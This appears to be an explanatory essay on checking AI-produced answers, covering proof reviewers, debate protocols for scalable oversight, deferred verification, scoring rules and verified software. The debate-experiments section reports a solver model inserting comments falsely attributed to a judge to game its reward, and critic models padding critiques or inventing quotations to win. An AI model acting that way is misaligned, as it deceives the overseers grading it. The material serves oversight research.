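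These tests used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results survived after corrections. A reviewer that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have rejected all 11, so deciding which errors are fatal matters as much as finding them.

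OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review. In another project, OSVerify approved proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, and experts later confirmed them. These successes are impressive, but we can't calculate from them how likely OSVerify is to be wrong about the next proof.

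### How a weak checker can question a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions has an advantage over a reviewer that only reads what it receives. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, randomly swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the friend has to guess and has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

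In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a stronger prover unpredictable questions that the prover can keep answering correctly only if the claim is true. By the early 1990s, computer scientists had proved that such a checker can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. The method turns the computation into equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. A false equation fails at almost every point, so the tests are very likely to expose a false claim.

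Writing those equations requires the exact rules of the computation, and nobody has such rules for human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting these methods to human judgement as implausible, because people would essentially have to "read the code" behind the judgement.

Debate replaces the equations with a second AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, mainly to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to grade. One system, usually called Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. A person decides which system wins.

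*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

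If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false too. Bob picks that claim, and Alice has to support it with smaller claims. At least one of those must also be false. Halving the argument each round would reduce a million steps to one in 20 rounds, but only if Bob knows each time which half contains the mistake.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

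Beth Barnes and her colleagues tried debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in a 2020 post (available in audio as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

For example, fast tests can show that a large number such as RSA-896 isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that RSA-896 is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor, which she can do without knowing where the factors are. Bob knows that she is lying, but he can't say which range contains the smaller factor without finding it, which took 30 GPU-years. If he guesses, he has to guess correctly about 448 times in a row. Otherwise the judge ends up looking at a range that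 contains no factor, and Alice wins.

In this example the judge could run the fast test, but most questions have no such shortcut. Alice could also be required to write out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often won't work because an argument short enough for an AI system to follow may become impossibly long when written that way.

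### Betting on where the mistake is

In prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her argument into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one directly. Alice earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large.

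Suppose Alice divides the possible values of RSA-896's smaller factor into 100 ranges, and neither debater knows which range contains it. Bob can give each range a 1% chance of containing it. Whichever range Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument, though. If a correct proof has 100 steps and he gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, those small doubts can add up to certainty that the proof fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if small doubts about its parts can cause only limited doubt about its conclusion:

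$$\text{chance that the conclusion changes} \le \rho \times \text{largest chance that any one part is wrong}$$

Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, compared with 100 for the 100-step proof. A 1% doubt about each study therefore creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

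Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win. They also proved that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice without needing vastly more computing power than she has, on average over many questions but not necessarily on each one. Their proof uses the right answers to construct this Bob, so training would have to find him some other way. The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its present authors found and fixed in a version dated July 2026.

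Li and colleagues strengthened the result in October 2026. In their version, Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part of the argument at random, with probabilities calculated from its structure. If Alice's conclusion is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false claim.

For example, suppose each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, ρ is 4, and there are three rounds. The full argument has 970,299 small claims at the bottom. A single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

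Li and colleagues also proved that no method that uses human judgement only for verdicts can do substantially better. For a proof in which every step matters, random sampling therefore saves nothing over reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Debate in experiments

In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but often made little difference when everyone had the same information.

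In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general subject.

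Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could easily be luck. A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time on a choice between two statements multiplies the odds that the chosen statement is true by only about 1.4.

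Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though that drop could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept it. Letting the critic choose its side is a fairer test than forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not have given. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. In those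 three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two critic-judge pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critic may be enough for someone screening answers today.

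*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two expert models try to resolve their disagreement together. The paper uses only questions on which the models initially disagreed. This avoids artificial arguments but excludes every question on which both models made the same mistake, where a critic would have no objection to raise.

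Training is a harder test of a judge, because a model rewarded for the judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

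The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words largely fixed this, though it left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The researchers think debaters will probably end up exploiting the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them.

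### When the judge can't settle the small steps

The theory of debate assumes that a person can correctly judge the small claims at the end of a debate. Suppose the judge gets 10% of them wrong at random. In the example with a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, an honest Alice would lose 10% of her debates, while a dishonest one might lose only 11.25%. Over 190 debates, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least once, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied.

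Asking several people about each small claim would reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make. Training a debater to win rewards it for steering the argument towards claims that most people misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as one of the problems their method does not solve.

Some questions may never break down into claims that a person can settle. If Alice argues that a tax reform will raise employment, a judge can check whether a study she cites exists and whether she reported it correctly, but not whether workers in this country will respond as the workers in the study did. Dividing that claim by age, region or industry only produces more predictions that the judge can't check.

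The theory also assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on how the small answers combine into a large one. Economists may accept every study Alice cites and still disagree about whether one good experiment outweighs ten surveys. Alice also has to know the right answers to the smaller questions. If neither debater knows how workers will respond, the debate can expose a false citation or a bad calculation but can't supply the missing knowledge.

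People would also struggle to notice that a debater had learned to exploit the judge. Because their mathematics problems had known answers, Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling while the judge's approval rose. They could not have measured the accuracy of advice on tax reform, so they would have seen only the rising approval.

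## When is it better to wait for a later check than to act now?

Someone who can't check an answer today may be able to check it in ten years, with more data, a better instrument or a faster proof checker. Deferred verification means recording the answer now and checking it then. In the meantime, people have to decide whether to use the answer, which depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

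### Recording a claim so that people can check it later

Whoever records a claim should write down what would count against it. "This tax reform will help young workers" is too vague to check, because almost any outcome could fit it. A more checkable claim is "Employment among people under 25 will be at least two percentage points higher in 2031 than in 2027." Even if that forecast is correct, it won't show that the reform helped, because employment might have risen without it.

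The claim also needs a public date, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Today people can publish a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the hash of the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. Anyone with a better checker in 2036 can use the hash to confirm that they have the same proof. Someone could still publish hashes or anagrams of 20 predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so people should announce how many predictions they have hidden this way and reveal them all.

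Anyone who builds on an unchecked claim C should say that their result depends on it. For example, an author who needs C to prove a theorem A can state the theorem as "if C, then A". Later authors then have to prove C or keep the condition. If C turns out to be false, they know which results to withdraw.

If a later check gives no verdict, the people running it should record that it gave none. Two checkers that came with Lean did not process the Riemann proof because those versions didn't support one of its definitions. Sutherland recorded this as neither a pass nor a rejection, and a newer version of one of the checkers accepted the proof.

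### Sixteen years to confirm the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that consisted of a long text and three large computer calculations. The problem had a history of false claims, and Hales had published counterexamples to one of them. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that he therefore hoped for swift publication. Twelve referees worked on the proof for years, until they were exhausted and quit.

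*Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (Cambridge University Press) reports that the referees found no errors in the parts of the proof they checked, but didn't have the time or energy to verify everything. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

Hales had by then started a project to write a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. His team finished in 2014, with about half a million lines of code. The proof was too large for one session of the proof assistant HOL Light, so Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe a main theorem with two conditions:

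$$\text{nonlinear inequalities} \;\wedge\; \text{classification of graphs} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Kepler conjecture}$$

In "A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture", Hales and his colleagues proved the conditions of their main theorem separately. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. They proved the classification in Isabelle and translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, and they considered this translation their greatest vulnerability to error.

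The referees had been right about the theorem, but the proof they read contained hundreds of small errors and one significant one, in the most technically challenging part of the text. The team corrected them, publishing the repair of the significant error in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The formal proof also follows a different argument, because Hales rewrote the proof around a better way to divide up space that Christian Marchal found in 2007. Hales and colleagues therefore don't claim to have verified the 1998 proof. A later check may confirm an answer without confirming the reasons originally given for it.

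Mathematicians used the work before it had been formally proved. By 2011 Hales had used one of its inequalities to settle two other open problems in geometry. A mistake in that inequality would have cast doubt on those results too, but it wouldn't have hurt anyone, and the 16-year delay didn't hurt anyone either.

### A primality test with a condition attached

In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The test uses an odd number *n*, with *n* − 1 written as 2ˢ × *d* where *d* is odd, and a smaller positive whole number *a*, called a base. It calculates the remainder when *aᵈ* is divided by *n*, then squares that remainder and takes the remainder on division by *n* again, up to *s* − 1 times. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1.

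For *n* = 91, *n* − 1 is 2 × 45, so there is only one remainder to check. With base 3 the remainder is 27, which proves that 91 isn't prime. With base 9 it is 1, which doesn't show that 91 is composite (7 × 13).

The test is therefore reliable only if it is run with enough bases. Miller showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number has a base below a fairly low limit that reveals it as composite. Eric Bach later showed, under the same hypothesis, that this limit can be set at 2(ln *n*)². For a number the size of RSA-896, that means trying about 770,000 bases, which is feasible, while trying every base below *n* would take far too long.

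Only the test's "prime" result depended on the hypothesis. A revealing base proves that a number is composite whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis had been false, the test might have classified some composite number as prime.

People who needed primes found ways to test for them without assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to reveal a composite number, so the chance that 20 randomly chosen bases all fail is less than one in a trillion. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test that is always right, runs in polynomial time and relies on no unproved assumption. When a proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026, hardly anyone still needed it to test for primes.

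That proof settles a conditional result only if it covers what the result assumed. *Miller's primality test* (1979) gives a simplified version of the test that needs the hypothesis only for certain Dirichlet L-functions. The Lean proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions, so it covers Miller's assumption. *Riemann Hypothesis and Computational Complexity* (2004) calls this assumption the Extended Riemann Hypothesis and notes that many other problems in computational number theory still required it. Other mathematicians use that name for a broader hypothesis, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

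Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that if the broader version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, infinitely many primes have reciprocals whose decimals repeat with the longest possible cycle. For example, the decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Hooley's result is still conditional because it depends on the broader version. If a paper's only stated condition is "assuming the Riemann hypothesis," readers have to work out which results are now unconditional.

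### Checking AI proofs after their release

Many of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came without Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that efforts to formalise particular results and whole bodies of knowledge have grown since OpenAI's October release. People are also checking older human work this way. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It had some problems, and the repaired version ran to more than 500 pages. A formal verification followed in November 2026.

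While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the company Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. As with the Kepler conjecture, the published proofs contained mistakes but the main results were correct. But this is weak evidence about new AI papers, because specialists had spent decades studying and using the papers that Axiom formalised.

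A later check can also be wrong. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's collection differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways, so the code doesn't always check the written argument.

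Some mathematicians avoid a long wait by checking as they go. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes papers on differential equations that run to more than 100 pages and typically divide into five or six largely separate parts. Taylor and his collaborators have AI models formalise parts of their work as checkpoints, which lets them take bigger risks in the rest. If each of six parts had a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, all six would be sound only 53% of the time. A checkpoint can expose a mistake before the collaborators spend months relying on it. Taylor says about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that the formal versions of his papers were correct.

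### When is waiting worth the delay?

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *B* the benefit of acting on it now if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong. Let *D* be the part of the benefit that people lose by waiting. A decisive check passes every right answer and no wrong one, so someone who waits for it never suffers the loss:

$$\text{value of acting now} = pB - (1-p)L$$

$$\text{value of waiting} = p(B - D)$$

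Waiting is therefore better when

$$(1-p)L > pD$$

Suppose an AI system has designed a faster control program, with a safety proof that nobody can yet check. The proof is 90% likely to be right. The benefit of the program is 100, and the harm from delay is 20. The harm from a failure is 500 if the program runs a chemical plant and 100 if it runs a warehouse.

| | Chemical plant (*L* = 500) | Warehouse (*L* = 100) |
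|---|---|---|
| Act now | 90 − 50 = 40 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Wait for a decisive check | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |

The rule is equivalent to acting when the odds that the answer is right exceed *L*/*D*. For the chemical plant, the odds must be better than 25 to 1, or a probability above about 96%. For the warehouse, they must be better than only 5 to 1, or about 83%. A threshold is useful because nobody knows *p* exactly for an uncheckable answer. If the plant's managers think *p* is somewhere between 70% and 95%, they should wait, and they can decide this without settling on a number.

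Faster checking strengthens the case for waiting. Formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took Anthropic's agents 11 days in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. If a faster check reduced the loss caused by delay from 20 to 2, waiting would be worth 88 and be the better choice even for the warehouse.

Most checks aren't decisive. If a check passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and people act only on answers that pass, then:

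$$\text{value of waiting} = p\,s\,(B - D) - (1-p)\,f\,L$$

The careful check in the first section's example passed 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. For the chemical plant, waiting for such a check is worth about 62, well above the 40 for acting now. The lenient check passed 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Waiting for that check is worth only about 35, so the managers would do better to act now than to wait for a check that rejects so few wrong answers.

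The check may also never arrive. If the opportunity is then lost, waiting for a decisive check is worth 72 multiplied by the chance that somebody checks the answer in time. For the plant, waiting is better only if this chance is above 56%.

If people can undo an action, *L* includes only the damage done before they find the mistake and the cost of reversing it. For example, a programmer can reinstall the warehouse's old software overnight. If an action is irreversible, like releasing a modified virus, *L* has to include every option people lose, such as switching to a better plan, which usually favours waiting.

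Waiting can be irreversible too. If a patient will die before anyone can test a proposed treatment, *D* is as large as *B* and waiting is worth nothing. With *L* still at 500, acting is worth 40, so it is the better choice.

Acting on a small scale and waiting with the rest has, by itself, a value between that of acting fully now and that of waiting. If the chemical company ran the new program in a tenth of the plant now and waited with the rest, the value would be 68.8, less than the 72 for waiting everywhere. A small trial is worthwhile if it can show whether the program is safe, because it then serves as the check.

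### Scoring answers before anyone knows the truth

People who have to wait decades for an outcome can't use it to reward good forecasts today. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters more the closer they come to the typical forecast of a separate, skilled group. If forecasters expect that group to look for the truth and can't communicate with it, their best strategy is usually to look for the truth too.

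In an experiment on questions that later resolved, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcomes. The researchers also had superforecasters use the method to estimate how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent, and nobody could score those estimates directly.

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Suppose a forecaster discovers that a widely used dataset is faulty and lowers her estimate from 60% to 10%. If the other group doesn't know about the fault, she will score better by submitting 60%. The best-scoring answer also depends on which group sets the target. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

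The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards people for knowing something that others don't. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how many people will give each answer. An answer then earns

$$\text{information score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

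For example, suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 people say yes and predict 80% will agree with them. The other 35 say no but predict only 30% will agree, because they know many people will make this mistake. The average predicted shares are about 76% for yes and 23% for no. The correct answer, "no", is more common than people predicted and scores +0.42, while "yes" scores −0.16.

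Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, but his proof makes strong assumptions. The group must be large, its members must start from the same beliefs and update them by the rules of probability, and each person's opinion must be evidence of what others think. Copies of one AI model would not be a suitable group.

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested a simpler rule, which chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Another study gave some psychologists an incentive, based on the truth serum, to be honest about their research practices. About 1.7% of them admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. This is evidence that the incentive made people more candid,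 but it doesn't prevent them from being honestly mistaken.

Both methods work only if somebody in the group has useful evidence. If every economist relies on the same wrong theory of taxation, they can predict one another's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the reform. The scores can help people choose a provisional answer, but they can't replace the later check.

### How deferred checks go wrong

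People often build on an unchecked claim before anyone returns to it. Suppose each result in a chain relies on the one before, and each new step is 99% likely to be sound. The whole argument for the fiftieth result then has only a 61% chance of being sound. If 30 results instead all rely directly on one claim with a 10% chance of being wrong, an error in that claim would make all 30 arguments fail together. Each new use of a claim raises *L*, so one that was safe to act on when it appeared may need a check once many people depend on it.

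Many claims never get a later check. Mathematicians have more reason to formalise a famous theorem than an obscure lemma in a collection of hundreds of papers. Anyone relying on a later check should therefore set a date and a budget for it at the start, and randomly select some of the obscure claims to check.

Even when a check finds a mistake, the people who relied on the claim may not notice. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that when a finding had failed to replicate, only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. With a list of the results that depend on a claim, whoever runs the check could notify the people who produced those results.

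A later AI reviewer may also repeat an earlier reviewer's mistake, since even different models often make the same ones. Waiting can make this more likely. If people publish a wrong answer in 2026 and repeat it for four years, a model trained in 2030 may learn it as fact, and its agreement would then add little evidence that the answer is right. A formal proof avoids this problem, provided that people check the formal statement, because a proof kernel doesn't learn from published text. For other claims, people can use a reviewer whose training data ended before the claim appeared, if they know the claim's date, but an older model may not be good enough to find the mistake.

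## Which fields permit which kinds of check?

Some questions allow several of these checks, and others allow none. A question's field is a rough guide to which checks it allows, but the features of the question itself matter more.

A proof assistant can check an answer only if somebody can state the question formally. It takes about a line of code to state the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair tax. An experiment can check an answer only if it is affordable and does no serious harm. Checking by track record requires many similar questions whose answers are soon known. An AI system can build a track record on rain by forecasting the next day's weather hundreds of times a year, but it can't do the same for whether a country should leave the European Union, because a country makes that decision perhaps once.

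Agreement is good evidence if it comes from independent sources, but ten historians who all rely on the same chronicle have only one source. AI review helps most when the reasoning comes in steps that a reviewer can judge, and when somebody has measured the reviewer's error rates on similar questions. Waiting makes sense if the answer will become known later and people can survive a mistake in the meantime. It works for a forecast of light rain, but not for an assurance that a nuclear reactor can't melt down, because a mistake could kill people.

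### Nine fields compared

In this table, "works" means that a method, used well, can settle many of a field's typical questions. "In part" means that it settles only a few of them or gives weaker evidence.

| Field | Machine-checked proof | Experiment | Track record | Agreement between systems | AI review | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Works: people can state most questions formally | In part: computation finds counterexamples but can't try every case | In part: open problems are harder than solved ones | In part: systems share mistakes | In part: finds errors but misses some | Works: a proof doesn't go out of date |
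| Software correctness | Works: but only as well as the specification | In part: tests cover a sample of inputs | In part: each new program is different | In part: programs fail together | In part: finds bugs but can't rule them out | In part: faults appear in use, sometimes after the harm |
| Laboratory science | Fails: no proof reveals what a substance does | Works: if the result can exclude rival explanations | In part: hypotheses vary too much | In part: systems read the same papers | In part: catches bad analysis, not bad samples | Works: others can repeat the experiment |
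| Medicine | Fails: nobody has exact rules for a human body | Works: except for rare or slow effects | In part: success with one drug says little about another | In part: systems read the same trials | In part: catches errors in reports | In part: some patients can't wait |
| Weather | Fails: nobody can measure the air exactly | Fails: nobody can rerun a storm | Works: forecasts resolve within days | In part: averaging helps, but models share data | In part: can flag odd forecasts | Works: but often too late to act |
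| Economics and public policy | In part: confirms a model's algebra, not its assumptions | In part: small trials are possible, national ones rarely | In part: forecasts resolve, but effects don't | In part: systems learn the same theories | In part: catches false citations | In part: the outcome appears, but the alternative never does |
| History | Fails: evidence about the past is incomplete | In part: laboratories can date surviving objects | In part: systems can guess dates that historians know | In part: systems rely on the same sources | In part: can check quotations | In part: new evidence may never turn up |
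| Safety of advanced AI | Fails: nobody can define safe behaviour formally | In part: weaker systems may not resemble stronger ones | In part: a system may recognise tests | In part: systems may share the same fault | In part: the reviewer may be unsafe too | Fails: a serious mistake may be irreversible |
| Ethics | In part: shows what follows from premises, not whether they are true | Fails: facts alone don't settle values | Fails: no agreed answers to score against | Fails: systems learn the same opinions | In part: finds contradictions | Fails: opinions change, but nobody agrees on a test |

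Agreement and AI review work only partly in almost every field, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as each other, whatever the field. The other methods vary more by field. A single cell can include both a question people can settle in a second and one they may never settle.

### Verified software that does the wrong thing

A program's specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every input, which testing can't do, but the specification may be wrong or leave something out.

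Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and used an automatic prover to check it. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions in the collection. One program handled SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. The two computers have to derive the same secret keys by combining four pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them:

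$$\text{standard: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \textit{session id}) \qquad \text{agent: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \textit{session id})$$

The computers' opening exchange seemed to work because it didn't depend on that order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written. The proof was correct, but for this program it covered faults such as reading outside the permitted memory, not the order of the data, which nobody had specified. If the agent had tested its program only against a second copy, the test would have missed the mistake because both copies would have made the same swap.

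An encryption program in the collection packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof and the official tests for the smallest version, but those for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Wrong specifications may be common. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit a collection of 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written Lean specification. The agents found arguable mistakes in 80 of the specifications, and the collection's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one sensible reading, so a specification could match the words and still not be what the author meant.

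Specifications for software in use probably get more scrutiny than these did. But *DafnyCert* (2026) mentions an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug would have let an incorrect program pass.

AI systems write weak specifications too. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that paired numbers have no common factor greater than 1. It required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A prover would accept a program that produced this pair, even though the program would be wrong.

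People can look for such gaps by trying to think of a bad program that meets the specification. For example, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that files get smaller.

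The proofs were still valuable. kirancodes reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that an AI agent put lean-zip through 105 million test runs and found no memory faults in the verified code. The agent found one bug in the software that Lean programs run on and another in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data could crash it.

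### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and randomised trials show that it reduces relapses. Researchers still dispute how it does so, because lithium interferes with several enzymes at once. They can block each enzyme in cells or mice, but they can't remove one from a patient's brain to see whether lithium still works.

If an AI system claimed that lithium works through one particular enzyme, another successful trial of lithium would be almost no evidence for that claim, because patients would improve whichever enzyme was responsible.

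Researchers can sometimes test a mechanism more directly. In 2019 Ann Lin and colleagues removed the supposed targets of several cancer drugs from cancer cells. Every drug they tested still killed the cells, so the accepted explanation of how the drugs worked was wrong.

A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. The mechanism matters more to someone who wants to design a better drug or predict which patients it will harm. If an AI answer claims an effect and explains it, the effect and the explanation therefore need separate checks.

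### What did Brexit cost?

Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated that by 2025 Brexit had made the British economy 6% to 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe a Britain that voted to stay, so they had to estimate how its economy would have done.

They compared Britain with up to 33 other countries, weighted in five ways. One was a synthetic control, in which an algorithm calculates the mix of countries that best matches Britain before the vote. That mix was 61% United States, 11% Estonia and about 10% Greece, with five other countries making up the rest. They also compared British firms that had depended heavily on the EU with firms that had not.

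Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that comparing countries can't entirely separate the effects of Brexit from those of Covid, which arrived within weeks of Britain's departure and affected countries differently. Brexit may also have hurt the other countries, which would make the estimate too low. Comparing firms separates the two effects better, because the firms most affected by Brexit were not the ones most affected by Covid. But firms with no direct ties to the EU probably suffered from Brexit too, so this comparison probably also understates the damage.

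The economist Jessop argued in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'* that the figure is implausibly high. Britain's economy had grown by about 12% since 2016, more than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Another 8% would have put it ahead of every G7 country except the United States. According to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, he also objected to the heavy weight on the United States, which has grown unusually fast since 2020.

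That objection applies mainly to the weightings in which the United States counts heavily, and Britain did worse than the comparison countries under all five weightings. Jessop replies that Britain may have little in common with many of the countries in the broad averages. The comparison countries are meant to stand in for a Britain that never existed, so no observation can settle which of them resemble it.

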